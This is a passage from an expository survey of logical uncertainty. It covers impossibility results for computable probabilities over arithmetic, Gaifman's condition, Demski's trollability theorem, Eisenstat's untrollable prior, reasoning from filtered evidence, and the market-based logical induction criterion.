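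This proof never uses the addition rule for probabilities, so giving up that rule would not help. We have to relax either computability or the requirement on theorems and refutable sentences.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same limit while pursuing a project of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted probabilities that cover a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that a machine could use. Mercier and colleagues first try weakening computability to computability in the limit, where a program outputs guesses that eventually settle on the right value. They go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences already accepted, in which case they accept its negation. A program can't be sure that no contradiction will ever turn up, but it can assume none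 will and revise its guesses if one does. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Averaging several such assignments, built from different starting assumptions, gives intermediate probabilities that evidence can change.

They are not satisfied with the result, because the program's output never shows how close its current guess is to the limit, or even whether the guess is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the errors shrink. Without such a guarantee, Mercier and colleagues write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They suggest weakening full coherence instead, for example by requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A, and that A implies B, be certain of B.

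*Logical Induction* accepts computability in the limit because a reasoner can always learn more by thinking for longer. But good behavior in the limit is not enough. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that starts by giving every sentence probability 0 and raises a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, it gives 1 to all the theorems and to nothing else. But it gives 0 both to an undecidable sentence and to its negation, and until it finds a proof, it gives no useful probabilities for the first digit of a huge power of 3. Logical induction, covered in a later section, also constrains the reasoner's beliefs along the way.

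### Learning from examples can mean rejecting a truth

Logicians classify statements about numbers by how "for every" and "there is" alternate in them. A Π1 statement has the form "every number has this property", where a program can check the property for any given number. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking even numbers one by one could refute the conjecture by finding a counterexample, but could never prove it.

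A Π2 statement has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check the relation R for any given pair. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. A search cannot even establish that some n is a counterexample, because however long it goes without finding twin primes above n, a pair may lie further on. The claim that a program halts on every input is also Π2, since it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped.

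It seems reasonable that someone who checks case after case of a true Π1 statement should assign it a probability that rises towards 1. In July 2013, at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this, "plus some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 statements. The quotation is from their abstract, which was published in MIRI's *New report* in 2014.

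A very weak coherence property is enough. Write P_n(A) for the probability that a reasoner gives statement A at stage n. The following four conditions produce the problem:

- A program computes P_n(A) for every statement and every stage.
- For each statement, P_n(A) tends to a limit as n grows.
- The limit is 1 for every true Π1 statement.
- If PA proves that two statements cannot both be true, their limits add up to at most 1.

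We can use Gödel's method of self-reference to build a statement S that is equivalent to "for every positive whole number k, there is a stage n after k at which P_n(S) is less than 1/k". A program can check whether P_n(S) is less than 1/k, so S is a Π2 statement.

Suppose that S is false. Then for some k, P_n(S) is at least 1/k at every stage after k. This is a true Π1 statement, so its probability tends to 1. PA proves that this statement and S cannot both be true, so the probability of S must tend to 0. But then P_n(S) eventually drops below 1/k, which is a contradiction. So S is true, which means P_n(S) keeps dropping below every positive threshold. Since P_n(S) has a limit, that limit is 0. In the limit, the reasoner therefore gives probability 0 to a true statement that is hardly longer than the program that computes the probabilities.

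Every Π2 statement is equivalent to the claim that a particular program halts on every input. There is therefore a program that always halts for which this reasoner's probability that it always halts converges to 0.

Requiring stronger coherence makes the conflict worse. Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* that no computably approximable assignment of probabilities can be both fully coherent in the limit and certain of all true Π1 statements. The proof repeats the Sorter argument one level up. Even a program that may revise its guesses cannot separate the sentences provable from PA plus all true Π1 statements from the sentences refutable from them.

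Garrabrant and colleagues give up certainty about true Π1 statements but keep computable approximation, coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism. A non-dogmatic reasoner never assigns probability 0 or 1 to a statement that has neither a proof nor a refutation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *sphere packing and logical uncertainty* suggests that Sawin and Demski's result should not alarm us much, because no program can compute which statements about the natural numbers are true, and so no computable method can rule out every rival theory, even in the limit.

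The statement that PA is consistent, for example, is Π1 because it is equivalent to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. If PA is consistent, it can verify this claim for each number separately, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the general statement. So adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent to PA never leads to a contradiction. A reasoner who learns only from proofs in PA will never find one that rules out this false theory, and so has some reason to leave it a little probability. A non-dogmatic reasoner must do so, whether or not its probabilities are computable, so no amount of checking will make it completely sure that PA is consistent.

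### Gaifman's condition turns probability into truth

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a more general form of learning from examples in 1964. His condition sets the probability of a universal statement equal to a limit:

P(for every x, A(x)) = limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) and A(1) and ... and A(n)).

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that for statements that begin with "there is", the corresponding limit uses "or" in place of "and". Gaifman's condition applies to every universal statement, however complicated A is, but the version in Sawin and Demski's theorem covers only Π1 statements.

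Gaifman's condition seems almost unavoidable if the objects form a list. If every swan has a number, for example, "all swans are white" means only that swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that if we allow only interpretations in which every object has a name, any probabilities that respect those interpretations satisfy the condition.

They also prove that full coherence over PA and Gaifman's condition together give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. PA proves or refutes every checkable statement, so coherence alone gives each of those probability 1 or 0. If a Π1 statement is true, each finite set of its cases has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole statement. If it is false, PA refutes one of its cases, so its probability is 0. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there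 is a pair of twin primes above n. Each of its cases is the negation of a Π1 statement, so it already has probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Applying Gaifman's condition again gives the conjecture itself probability 1 or 0 in the same way. Repeating this step covers statements with any number of alternating quantifiers.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. With such a formula, we could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. If a program could approximate the probabilities, even only in the limit, a formula of arithmetic could pick out the sentences with probability 1, which are exactly the true ones. So no program can approximate the probabilities. The same argument rules out any assignment that arithmetic can define, computable or not.

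Gaifman and Marc Snir knew this in 1982. They were interested in uncertainty about the physical world and accepted treating the truths of arithmetic as certain. They counted an assignment as definable if its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "object 50 is a white swan", were definable, because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain numerals but no other arithmetic, so the repair loses the rich language Putnam had asked for.

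They drop Gaifman's condition instead. This requires them to allow interpretations of PA that contain extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A universal statement can hold for every ordinary number and still fail for one of the extra objects, so its probability can be lower than the limit in Gaifman's condition. Dropping the condition allows the assignments described earlier that a program can compute in the limit, but the Sorter argument still rules out computable ones.

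Marcus Hutter and his coauthors instead kept Gaifman's condition in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, so that a reasoner could confirm general laws. They also wanted non-dogmatism, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The strong form of non-dogmatism requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some interpretation. This conflicts with Gaifman's condition, so they adopted a weaker form. As a result, their assignment has no computable approximation, which *Logical Induction* credits Sawin and Demski with showing.

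### Reserving certainty for what a theory proves

Gaifman's condition requires certainty about some statements that PA cannot prove. We might instead want a reasoner to be certain only of what follows from the axioms it has accepted. Garrabrant (2015) showed in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* that this is impossible if the reasoner must be able to accept any consistent set of axioms.

Let P(s | T) be the probability of sentence s given a consistent theory T. Garrabrant calls P coherent if it meets three conditions:

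1. If T proves that exactly one sentence on a finite list is true, the probabilities of those sentences given T add up to 1.
2. P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T with r added). This is the usual rule for conditional probability.
3. If s implies every axiom of T, then adding T to a theory R never lowers the probability of s.

The theorem is that no coherent P gives probability 1 only to sentences that T proves.

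To prove it, start with no axioms beyond logic and choose a sentence s that logic neither proves nor refutes. If the reasoner is already certain of s or of its negation, the theorem holds at once. Otherwise, choose a sentence r that would still be undecided if s were true. By the first condition,

P(s and r) + P(s and not r) = P(s),

so at least one of the two terms on the left is no more than half of P(s). Suppose it is the first. We add the axiom "if s, then r". This rules out the case in which s is true and r is false, and leaves every case in which s is false untouched. The odds of s against not-s were P(s) to P(not s), and they are now P(s and r) to P(not s), so they have fallen by at least half. If "s and not r" is the smaller term, we add "if s, then not r" instead, with the same effect.

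We can repeat this with a new r each time. If s starts at even odds, its odds are at most 1 to 1,024 after ten steps. Let T∞ be the theory with all the infinitely many axioms added. If s is false, every axiom of the form "if s, then ..." is automatically true, so not-s implies all of T∞. By the third condition, not-s is at least as probable given T∞ as it was after any finite number of steps, so its probability must be 1. The reasoner is therefore certain of not-s even though T∞ doesn't prove it, since a proof would use only finitely many axioms and we chose each r so that s remained possible at every finite step.

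Coin tosses make this more concrete. Suppose the reasoner treats s and all the r's as independent fair coins, with heads for true. The axioms then require that if s landed heads, so did every other coin. Ten other coins all land heads with probability 1/1,024, and infinitely many do so with probability 0. (*All Mathematicians are Trollable* also drives a probability down through well-chosen implications, by showing a reasoner true proofs in a chosen order.)

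Charlie Steiner argued in the comments on Garrabrant's post that the third condition follows from the other two. If s implies T, then "s and T" is equivalent to s, and the first condition gives them the same probability. The second condition then yields

P(s | R with T added) = P(s | R) / P(T | R),

which is at least P(s | R), because P(T | R) is at most 1. Garrabrant replied that this works only when T is finite, so that a single sentence can stand for it. The proof uses the third condition at the step to T∞, which has infinitely many axioms. In a follow-up to *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, Steiner pointed out that P already accepts infinite theories as inputs, so it would be odd to forbid them in the second condition. Extending that condition would close the gap, but it would also be an additional assumption. Garrabrant had posed the question of whether the theorem holds without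 the third condition as an open problem, and suspected that the condition could not be removed.

Other commenters disagreed about what to give up. One, orthonormal, was willing to let the reasoner become certain without a proof. T∞ gives the reasoner an infinite amount of what it counts as evidence against s, so its extreme odds aren't surprising.

János Kramár questioned whether a reasoner must be able to accept theories whose axioms no program can list. T∞ is likely to be one of them, because each choice of axiom depends on the reasoner's own probabilities, which may not be computable. Benya Fallenstein answered with a version that adds to arithmetic a property Q with no assigned meaning, and lets s be "0 has Q" and the r's be "1 has Q", "2 has Q" and so on. PA proves nothing in particular about Q, so a program can list the axioms of T∞ if it can compute the reasoner's probabilities for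 statements about Q. The coin-tossing reasoner's probabilities for these statements are computable, so Kramár's restriction doesn't help it. Fallenstein found this worrying, because we want a reasoner to be able to think about computations larger than the ones that produce its own probabilities, but added that the difficulty looked like a self-reference problem.

Kramár's restriction removes the contradiction for some reasoners. Programs can list only countably many theories, so a prior can give weight 1/2 to a complete, consistent extension of the first consistent theory, 1/4 to one of the second, and so on. Given any listable theory T, this reasoner is certain only of what T proves. If T leaves a sentence s open, then T with not-s added is also consistent and listable, so it has positive prior probability. But the reasoner's opinions about Q cannot be computable, because a program could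 then list T∞ and the contradiction would return.

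## Learning from proofs when their order can mislead

In Garrabrant's theorem, a reasoner becomes certain of something unproved because someone gives it axioms chosen to produce that certainty. In 2016 Abram Demski showed that a reasoner that accepts only theorems of PA is not much safer, because someone who chooses which theorems to prove, and in what order, can still move its beliefs almost anywhere.

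*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the post in which Demski proved this, concerns a reasoner whose probabilities meet three conditions:

- A program can compute them.
- They are propositionally coherent.
- No theorem of PA has probability 0. Demski calls this weak non-dogmatism, since it says nothing about undecidable sentences.

The reasoner does a Bayesian update on each theorem when someone proves it. For any sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, a "troll" who proves only true theorems can bring that probability as close to 0 as they like, then as close to 1, and keep alternating until someone proves or disproves x. Demski calls a reasoner with this weakness trollable.

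### Halving the odds with true theorems

Demski credits the short version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant. The troll first looks for a theorem t that has a probability of at most 1/2 if x is true. There must be one, since otherwise comparing probabilities given x with 1/2 would sort the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. (A program that only approximates could get stuck on an undecidable sentence at exactly 1/2. Moving the cut-off to 2/3 avoids this, and the odds then fall by at least a third each time, which is enough for the troll.)

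The troll then proves "if x, then t", which is a theorem because t is. This lowers the odds on x the same way the added axioms do in Garrabrant's theorem. If x starts at 0.8 and t has a probability of exactly 1/2 given x, the odds drop from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The reasoner still meets all three conditions after the update, so the troll can repeat this with another theorem. After twenty such proofs, the odds on x are at most 1 to 262,144. To raise them again, the troll uses the same method on not-x.

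The troll never lies, but it withholds information. Suppose the reasoner thinks t is equally likely whether x is true or false. If the troll had proved t, x would have stayed at 0.8, but the weaker statement "if x, then t" can only count against x. Mathematicians sometimes react similarly, and Demski's example is the Banach-Tarski paradox. Given the axiom of choice, a ball can be divided into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may become less confident in the axiom.

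Demski went on to show that the troll can work through all the theorems of PA, in any order, using each as t. After n proofs of this kind, the odds on x are the original odds multiplied by the probability, given x, that all n theorems hold. This probability approaches zero as n grows, because otherwise the prior would give a positive probability to all of PA's theorems holding at once, which a computable, propositionally coherent prior can't do. So it doesn't help the reasoner to predict what the troll will prove next.

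The troll can make an agent confidently wrong about a sentence that someone later proves, and the agent has to act in the meantime. This is a problem even if beliefs about undecidable sentences don't matter and proofs will eventually settle the rest. Demski was mainly worried that an agent's own theorem prover might happen to produce proofs in a misleading order, without any real troll.

### Why Demski wanted Bayesian updating

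The troll's method relies on Bayesian updating, so one way to stop the troll is to give that up. Demski was reluctant to do so because of an argument he had made in an earlier post, *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. The argument appeals to reflective stability, which means that an agent doesn't want to replace its own reasoning. Roughly, if an agent thinks a certain response to a proof is best before seeing the proof, it should still think so afterwards.

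Suppose an agent now gives x a probability of 0.3 conditional on a proof of t, but its built-in rule will move x to 0.6 when the proof arrives. The agent can foresee that it will then pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if x is true. It now estimates that the ticket will be worth 30 cents, so it would like to rewrite the rule. Bayesian updating removes this motive because the agent's later probabilities are the conditional probabilities it already has.

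Resistance to trolls therefore seemed to conflict with reflective stability. An agent that updates in some other way has a reason to modify itself, and the modification it judges best may make it trollable.

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* had also proposed that when someone proves t, the agent should update on "t is provable" instead of on t, so that a proof from another computer can count for as much as one of its own. This doesn't stop the troll, because Demski's main theorem also covers this kind of update. The troll then targets the statement that x is not refutable.

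In June 2016 Demski withdrew part of the argument for Bayesian updating. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (GLS is the provability logic he had been using) separates two ways of endorsing a future self. An agent might approve of the plans its future self will make, or it might expect its future beliefs to match its present conditional probabilities. The second doesn't follow from the first. We trust a calculator without knowing what answer it will give. In the same way, an agent can adopt the policy that whatever probability its later self will give x is the right one.

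The two kinds of endorsement coincide only if the agent knows exactly how it will react to the proof, as the agent with the ticket did. An agent that will spend hours thinking about a proof usually can't know this in advance. Its later beliefs may differ from its present conditional probabilities without giving it any reason to rewrite itself. The conflict between resisting trolls and reflective stability thus depends on the further assumption that the agent can predict its own reaction, which is least plausible for reasoners who are uncertain about mathematics.

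### Counting the announcement as the evidence

The other option keeps Bayesian updating but changes what the reasoner updates on. Someone at MIRI had suggested to Demski that the reasoner went wrong by ignoring where its information came from. An essay on the website Read the Sequences illustrates the standard Bayesian advice about this with a coin. If someone says that the fourth flip came up heads, we should condition on this speaker having said so, given how they select what to report, and not simply on the flip being heads.

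The Monty Hall problem shows how much this can matter. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door that doesn't have the prize behind it, in this case door 3. Conditioning on "the prize is not behind door 3" leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But if the prize is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, and if it is behind door 1, the host would have opened door 3 only half the time. Conditioning on "the host opened door 3" therefore gives door 2 a probability of 2/3, and contestants who switch do win two times out of three.

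In January 2018 Sam Eisenstat applied this idea to proofs. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski's account of the result, starts by giving every sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. We then draw sentences at random according to these weights to build an endless list. If a sentence contradicts the list so far by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone, we discard it and draw again. The probability of a sentence x is the chance that x appears anywhere in the list.

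The reasoner treats the list as the sequence of sentences that will be announced to it. When it hears its first theorem, it conditions on "this sentence was announced at step 1", and it does the same at each later step. A program can compute all the probabilities to any desired accuracy, because it can work out in advance how many draws are enough to make it almost certain that x or its negation has appeared, and ignore any later draws.

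Suppose x and not-x each have a weight of 0.01. As long as the announcements leave x open, the next sentence has at least a 1 percent chance of being x, so the probability of x can't fall below 0.01. For the same reason, it can't rise above 0.99. The troll can still announce "if x, then t", after which x is also ruled out if not-t comes up first. But all the sentences that could rule x out have a total weight of less than 1, so the probability of x stays at or above 0.01 however many of them the troll brings into play.

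The probabilities also converge. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and is large enough that the sentences outside it have a combined weight of 0.00001. Since x has a weight of 0.01, the chance of drawing x before any sentence outside the set is about 99.9 percent. (If x is drawn but contradicts the list, the list has already settled x.) So the probability of x depends almost entirely on how the sentences in the set are related. A finite set has only finitely many combinations of true and false, and announcements can rule out each combination only once. After the last elimination, the troll's announcements can't move the probability of x by more than a fraction of a percentage point. We can make this remaining movement as small as we like by choosing a larger set.

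This argument doesn't depend on the order of the announcements. The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears. If it eventually hears every theorem of PA, its beliefs become fully coherent in the limit.

Demski's 2016 theorem is still true. Eisenstat's prior is computable and propositionally coherent, gives no theorem probability 0, and is updated by Bayes' rule. If it were conditioned on the bare theorems, a troll could drive its probabilities up and down, as with any other prior that meets these conditions. The escape depends on which event counts as the evidence when someone proves a theorem, which the list of conditions did not specify. Coleman and Mandula's theorem in physics had a similar gap. Demski had already noticed that the choice of evidence might matter, and had tried "t is provable", which doesn't record when the proof arrived, without success.

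Redefining the evidence after a bad result can look like cheating. Demski later raised this worry in an imaginary argument between an orthodox Bayesian and a sceptic. The Bayesian answers that the situation determines what counts as evidence. The host in Monty Hall chooses which door to open, and a contestant who ignores this wins less often. The same defence works for Eisenstat's case, since a reasoner that hears theorems one at a time can record when it heard them. It works less well for conclusions an agent reaches by its own thinking. The sceptic points out that an agent with limited resources may register a fact without registering that it has observed it.

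### What the untrollable prior cannot learn

Eisenstat's bounds are much tighter for some sentences than for others. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or higher. For all but a finite number of sentences, the lower bound is below one in a million. A troll can still make the probabilities of those sentences swing widely before they settle, and the convergence theorem doesn't establish how long that will take.

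A more serious problem is that the prior learns very little from patterns. It treats announcements as draws from a fixed distribution, restricted only by propositional logic. Suppose the first thousand outputs of some program are all announced to be true. A person would start to trust the program, but this prior includes no hypothesis about the program's reliability that the evidence could strengthen. Demski calls the prior "dumb". If some law governs the world, the prior predicts that the law will be announced sooner or later, rather than inferring it from its effects.

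Within weeks, Appel tried to fix this in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). The obvious fix is to give some probability to the hypothesis that a particular program lists only truths. But then working out the probability of x requires knowing whether the program will ever list x, and there may be no limit to how long we'd have to wait to find out.

Appel instead used programs that act as checks. Each check reads the list so far and has a fixed time to accept or reject a proposed next sentence. The prior discards any check that runs out of time, rejects the true history, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. A weighted vote of the remaining checks determines what comes next, so a check that keeps getting things right gains influence. But Appel soon found that some useful checks eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The prior accounts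 for these future failures, so it comes to assign a probability near 1 that a rule which has always held will one day stop holding.

### An honest speaker who may list every theorem

Demski returned to the question in 2020 and found a reason for these difficulties. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* describes a listener who hears a series of claims from a speaker, and argues that a Bayesian listener can't meet all of these conditions:

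1. Rich hypothesis space: for every set of statements that some program can list, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
2. Belief in honesty: given that the speaker claims X at some time, the listener is certain of X.
3. Minimal consistency: the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
4. Computability: a program can compute the listener's beliefs.

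The speaker says only true things but chooses which ones to say, so the evidence can mislead. The third condition is weaker than propositional coherence. Full coherence would already rule out computability, so an impossibility theorem that assumed it would be unsurprising.

The proof again uses the theorems of PA. By the first condition, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing all of them. Suppose one such endless listing has probability w, and the speaker starts to follow it. The probability of hearing its first n entries falls towards w as n grows, so the probability that the speaker will continue the listing forever, given those entries, rises towards 1. Once it passes 90 percent, the listener is at least 90 percent sure, for each theorem of PA, that the speaker will claim it at some point. By the second condition, the listener must already give each theorem a probability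 of at least 90 percent. By the third, every refutable sentence has a probability of at most 10 percent. These beliefs separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can compute them.

All of this can hold even if the listener finds each next claim easy to predict. The listener still can't work out whether the speaker will ever make a given claim. Demski compares this to a friendship that is slowly turning into a romance. Each day may be easy to predict from the day before, even if neither person can tell where things will end up.

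Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by failing the first condition. For every sentence x, it assigns probability 1 to eventually observing either x or not-x. PA leaves some sentences undecided, so the prior assigns probability 0 to observing only PA's theorems forever. This makes the prior computable, but it also prevents an agent using it from learning that the sentences come from a theorem prover.

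Demski labeled the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because he wasn't sure that the first condition was strong enough. That condition gives some probability to the speaker listing a set, but the proof needs a positive probability for one particular listing. A commenter argued that if the hypotheses are programs, at least one listing has a positive probability, and Demski agreed. He also left open which events should count as observations. The result shows that computability fails for a listener with this particular kind of richness, but it doesn't directly show that every prior able to learn patterns is trollable.

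### Is honesty the premise to give up?

Demski argues that we can't avoid the problem by dropping the belief in perfect honesty, even though real speakers make mistakes, because the listener only needs to consider perfect honesty possible. If it gives honesty any positive probability, the same argument applies to its beliefs conditional on honesty, and those won't be computable. He also points out that the speaker stands for the listener's observations in general. The usual Bayesian treatment of selected evidence assumes that whatever we observe is true.

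A listener could go further and refuse to consider perfect honesty, arguing that no observation is perfect evidence. Demski accepts that this avoids the theorem. He doesn't find it appealing, but he has no strong argument against it. He suspects that the problem would return even if observations were only reliable enough to reveal a great deal in the long run, but he hasn't worked out how to state that assumption.

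One commenter thought the problem came from the word "ever". Believing that a speaker is honest means believing that anything they will ever say is true, over an unlimited future. In the commenter's version, Carol tells Alice the answers to various questions, and Bob then tests Alice on questions of his own. To make full use of Carol's honesty, Alice would have to know everything Carol will ever say. But she could instead believe only that whatever Carol says within the next 1,000 steps is correct. The commenter proposed that Alice hold this weaker belief as an "incomplete hypothesis", one that makes predictions about some things and leaves the rest open. Demski liked the example, but thought that weakening honesty in this way departed radically from the standard view. He also found it potentially concerning for alignment, since Alice couldn't even consider the possibility that Carol is perfectly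 honest.

Another commenter thought honesty was irrelevant, because the real problem was expecting the listener to foresee everything the speaker will say. Demski answered that the two conditions cause trouble only together. A listener can have a perfect model of the speaker and still have computable beliefs about what it will hear next. The difficulty arises because the ordinary laws of probability don't allow for consequences that the listener hasn't worked out yet.

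The Bayesian model of belief is therefore a better candidate for revision than honesty. Demski conceded that the result would be better presented as a limit on extending Eisenstat's prior than as a discovery about selected evidence.

### Easy to generate, hard to interpret

The proof relies on a speaker who never stops talking. If only finitely many remarks are possible, a program can compute the right beliefs, but perhaps not in any reasonable time. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) proves this for a decision-maker who knows exactly how a signal is produced and must choose an action after seeing it.

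In one of Liu's constructions, roughly, a machine holds two logic puzzles, one for each of two possible states of the world. It fills in the puzzle for the actual state at random and sends "yes" if the result is a solution. If only one puzzle has a solution, "yes" reveals the state. The machine is easy to run, but to interpret its signal, the decision-maker has to find out which puzzle can be solved, and no fast method is known for large puzzles.

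Liu shows that if P ≠ PP, a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP, no fast method always finds the best action unless a single action is best in every state. This holds even when there are only two possible signals. Approximation doesn't help if the method has to do well after every signal, because if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than the decision-maker could get by ignoring the signal. Simulating the process many times does work if the number of possible signals is limited and the decision-maker can accept a good result on average, with a small risk of failure.

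Demski admitted he had no practical case where the standard treatment of selected evidence fails. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from 2023, proposes one. In its example, two political camps each have many news sources of unknown reliability. Anyone persuaded by one camp finds most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's not, so judgements about the facts and about the sources depend on each other.

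Demski concluded that a reasoner that wants to predict as well as it can should use partial hypotheses and tolerate some inconsistency in its beliefs, which means giving up strict Bayesian updating on proofs. In June 2026, Mercier and colleagues wrote that there was still no fully satisfying framework for computable priors over arithmetic. Logical induction takes the approach Demski favoured. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on additional sentences is still a logical inductor, and it needs no record of who announced those sentences or when.

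## Logical induction as a weaker standard of coherence

The Dutch book argument demands too much of a reasoner that is still working out what its beliefs imply, since only a reasoner that already knows every theorem is safe from every bookmaker. Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) both called for a weaker test. Garrabrant and colleagues provide one by restricting who counts as a bookmaker. They require only that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's beliefs while keeping its own losses bounded. A reasoner that passes this test is called a logical inductor.

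"Logical Induction" starts from a list of 17 conditions that people had proposed for good reasoning about mathematics, not all of which are compatible. It presents an algorithm designed to meet two of them, computability and a practical form of resistance to Dutch books, and proves that ten more follow.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction models a reasoner as setting prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The reasoner has to buy or sell any number of shares at its prices, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 percent. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

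A trader is a strategy for placing an order each day. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to compute its order on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The order specifies how many shares to buy or sell at every possible set of prices, and these amounts must change continuously with the prices. A trader can buy 100 shares at 49.99 cents and sell 100 at 50 cents only if its order passes through every amount in between at the prices in between.

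Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so it isn't obvious what a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world. A world is plausible if it assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

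Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents after the theorem prover has published it. A trader who buys one share a day pays 50 cents for something worth $1 in every plausible world. After 100 days this trader is $50 ahead, and its profits keep growing without limit. Now suppose the reasoner halves the gap between the price and $1 every day, moving the price from 50 cents to 75, then 87.5. The trader's daily profits shrink to 25 cents, then 12.5, and never add up to more than $1, which the criterion allows. But another trader could double its order every day and keep making 50 cents a day, so a logical inductor has to correct the price faster.

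Traders can also force the reasoner to anticipate proofs. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this general claim. Let the nth sentence state that the program does so on input n. Running the program on input n yields a PA proof of the nth sentence, but that proof might take 2^n days to appear. A trader waits for a day n on which the nth sentence costs less than 90 cents, buys a share, holds it until the proof arrives and then looks for another. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it gains at least 10 cents each time. If such bargains kept appearing forever, its profits would have no limit. So from some n on, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a probability of at least 90 percent by day n, however long the proof takes. The same holds for 99 percent or any other level below 100.

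### How the algorithm sets its prices

The simplest case has a single trader. Given any set of prices, we can compute the trader's order, then raise the price of each sentence it buys and lower the price of each sentence it sells, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The order changes continuously with prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. A program can find prices close enough to these to limit the trader's profit on day n to 1/2^n dollars, so its total profit never exceeds $1.

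To deal with every efficient trader, the algorithm merges them into one. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and ignores a program's order if the program exceeds its limit. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n. The algorithm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), which limits the combined losses of all the copies to $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too. The algorithm prevents this by setting prices so that the merged trader never makes more than $1.

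### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the reasoner lacked the property being proved. If the price of a sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price converges. Prices converge even if an adversarial program chooses the order in which the theorem prover publishes its theorems. The limiting prices are also fully coherent. For example, if A and not-A settled at 30 and 40 cents, a trader could buy both for 70 cents and be sure of $1, without knowing what A is about.

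Another trader prevents dogmatism. It buys one share in a sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. If the price tended to 0, its holdings would grow without limit. If PA can't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world where each of those shares is worth $1. This is exploitation under the criterion, so the price of an undecidable sentence can't tend to 0 or, by a similar argument, to $1.

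When no efficient trader can find a pattern, the reasoner bases its probabilities on frequencies. If the late digits of pi are as unpredictable as they seem, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to each claim that a particular late digit is a 7.

Logical inductors can also have beliefs about their own prices. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would balance their orders. When orders vary continuously with price, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects to set later. Roughly, conditional on later being more than 95 percent sure of a sentence, it is already at least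 95 percent sure of it.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems about computable probabilities. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable but may be incoherent. They are guaranteed to be coherent only in the limit, which is not computable. The limiting prices can therefore have properties that no computable, coherent prior can have. For example, even if the theorem prover starts with logic alone, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms of PA being true together.

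### What the reasoner gives up

| Original condition | What a logical inductor achieves |
|---|---|
| Nobody can make a sure profit | No efficient trader makes unlimited profits with bounded losses |
| Beliefs are coherent every day | Beliefs are coherent in the limit |
| Every theorem has probability 1 | The probability of each theorem tends to 1 |
| Beliefs change by Bayesian updating | Today's probability is close to the expected later one |
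| The probability of every true Π1 statement tends to 1 | Confidence grows in ever larger finite sets of its cases |

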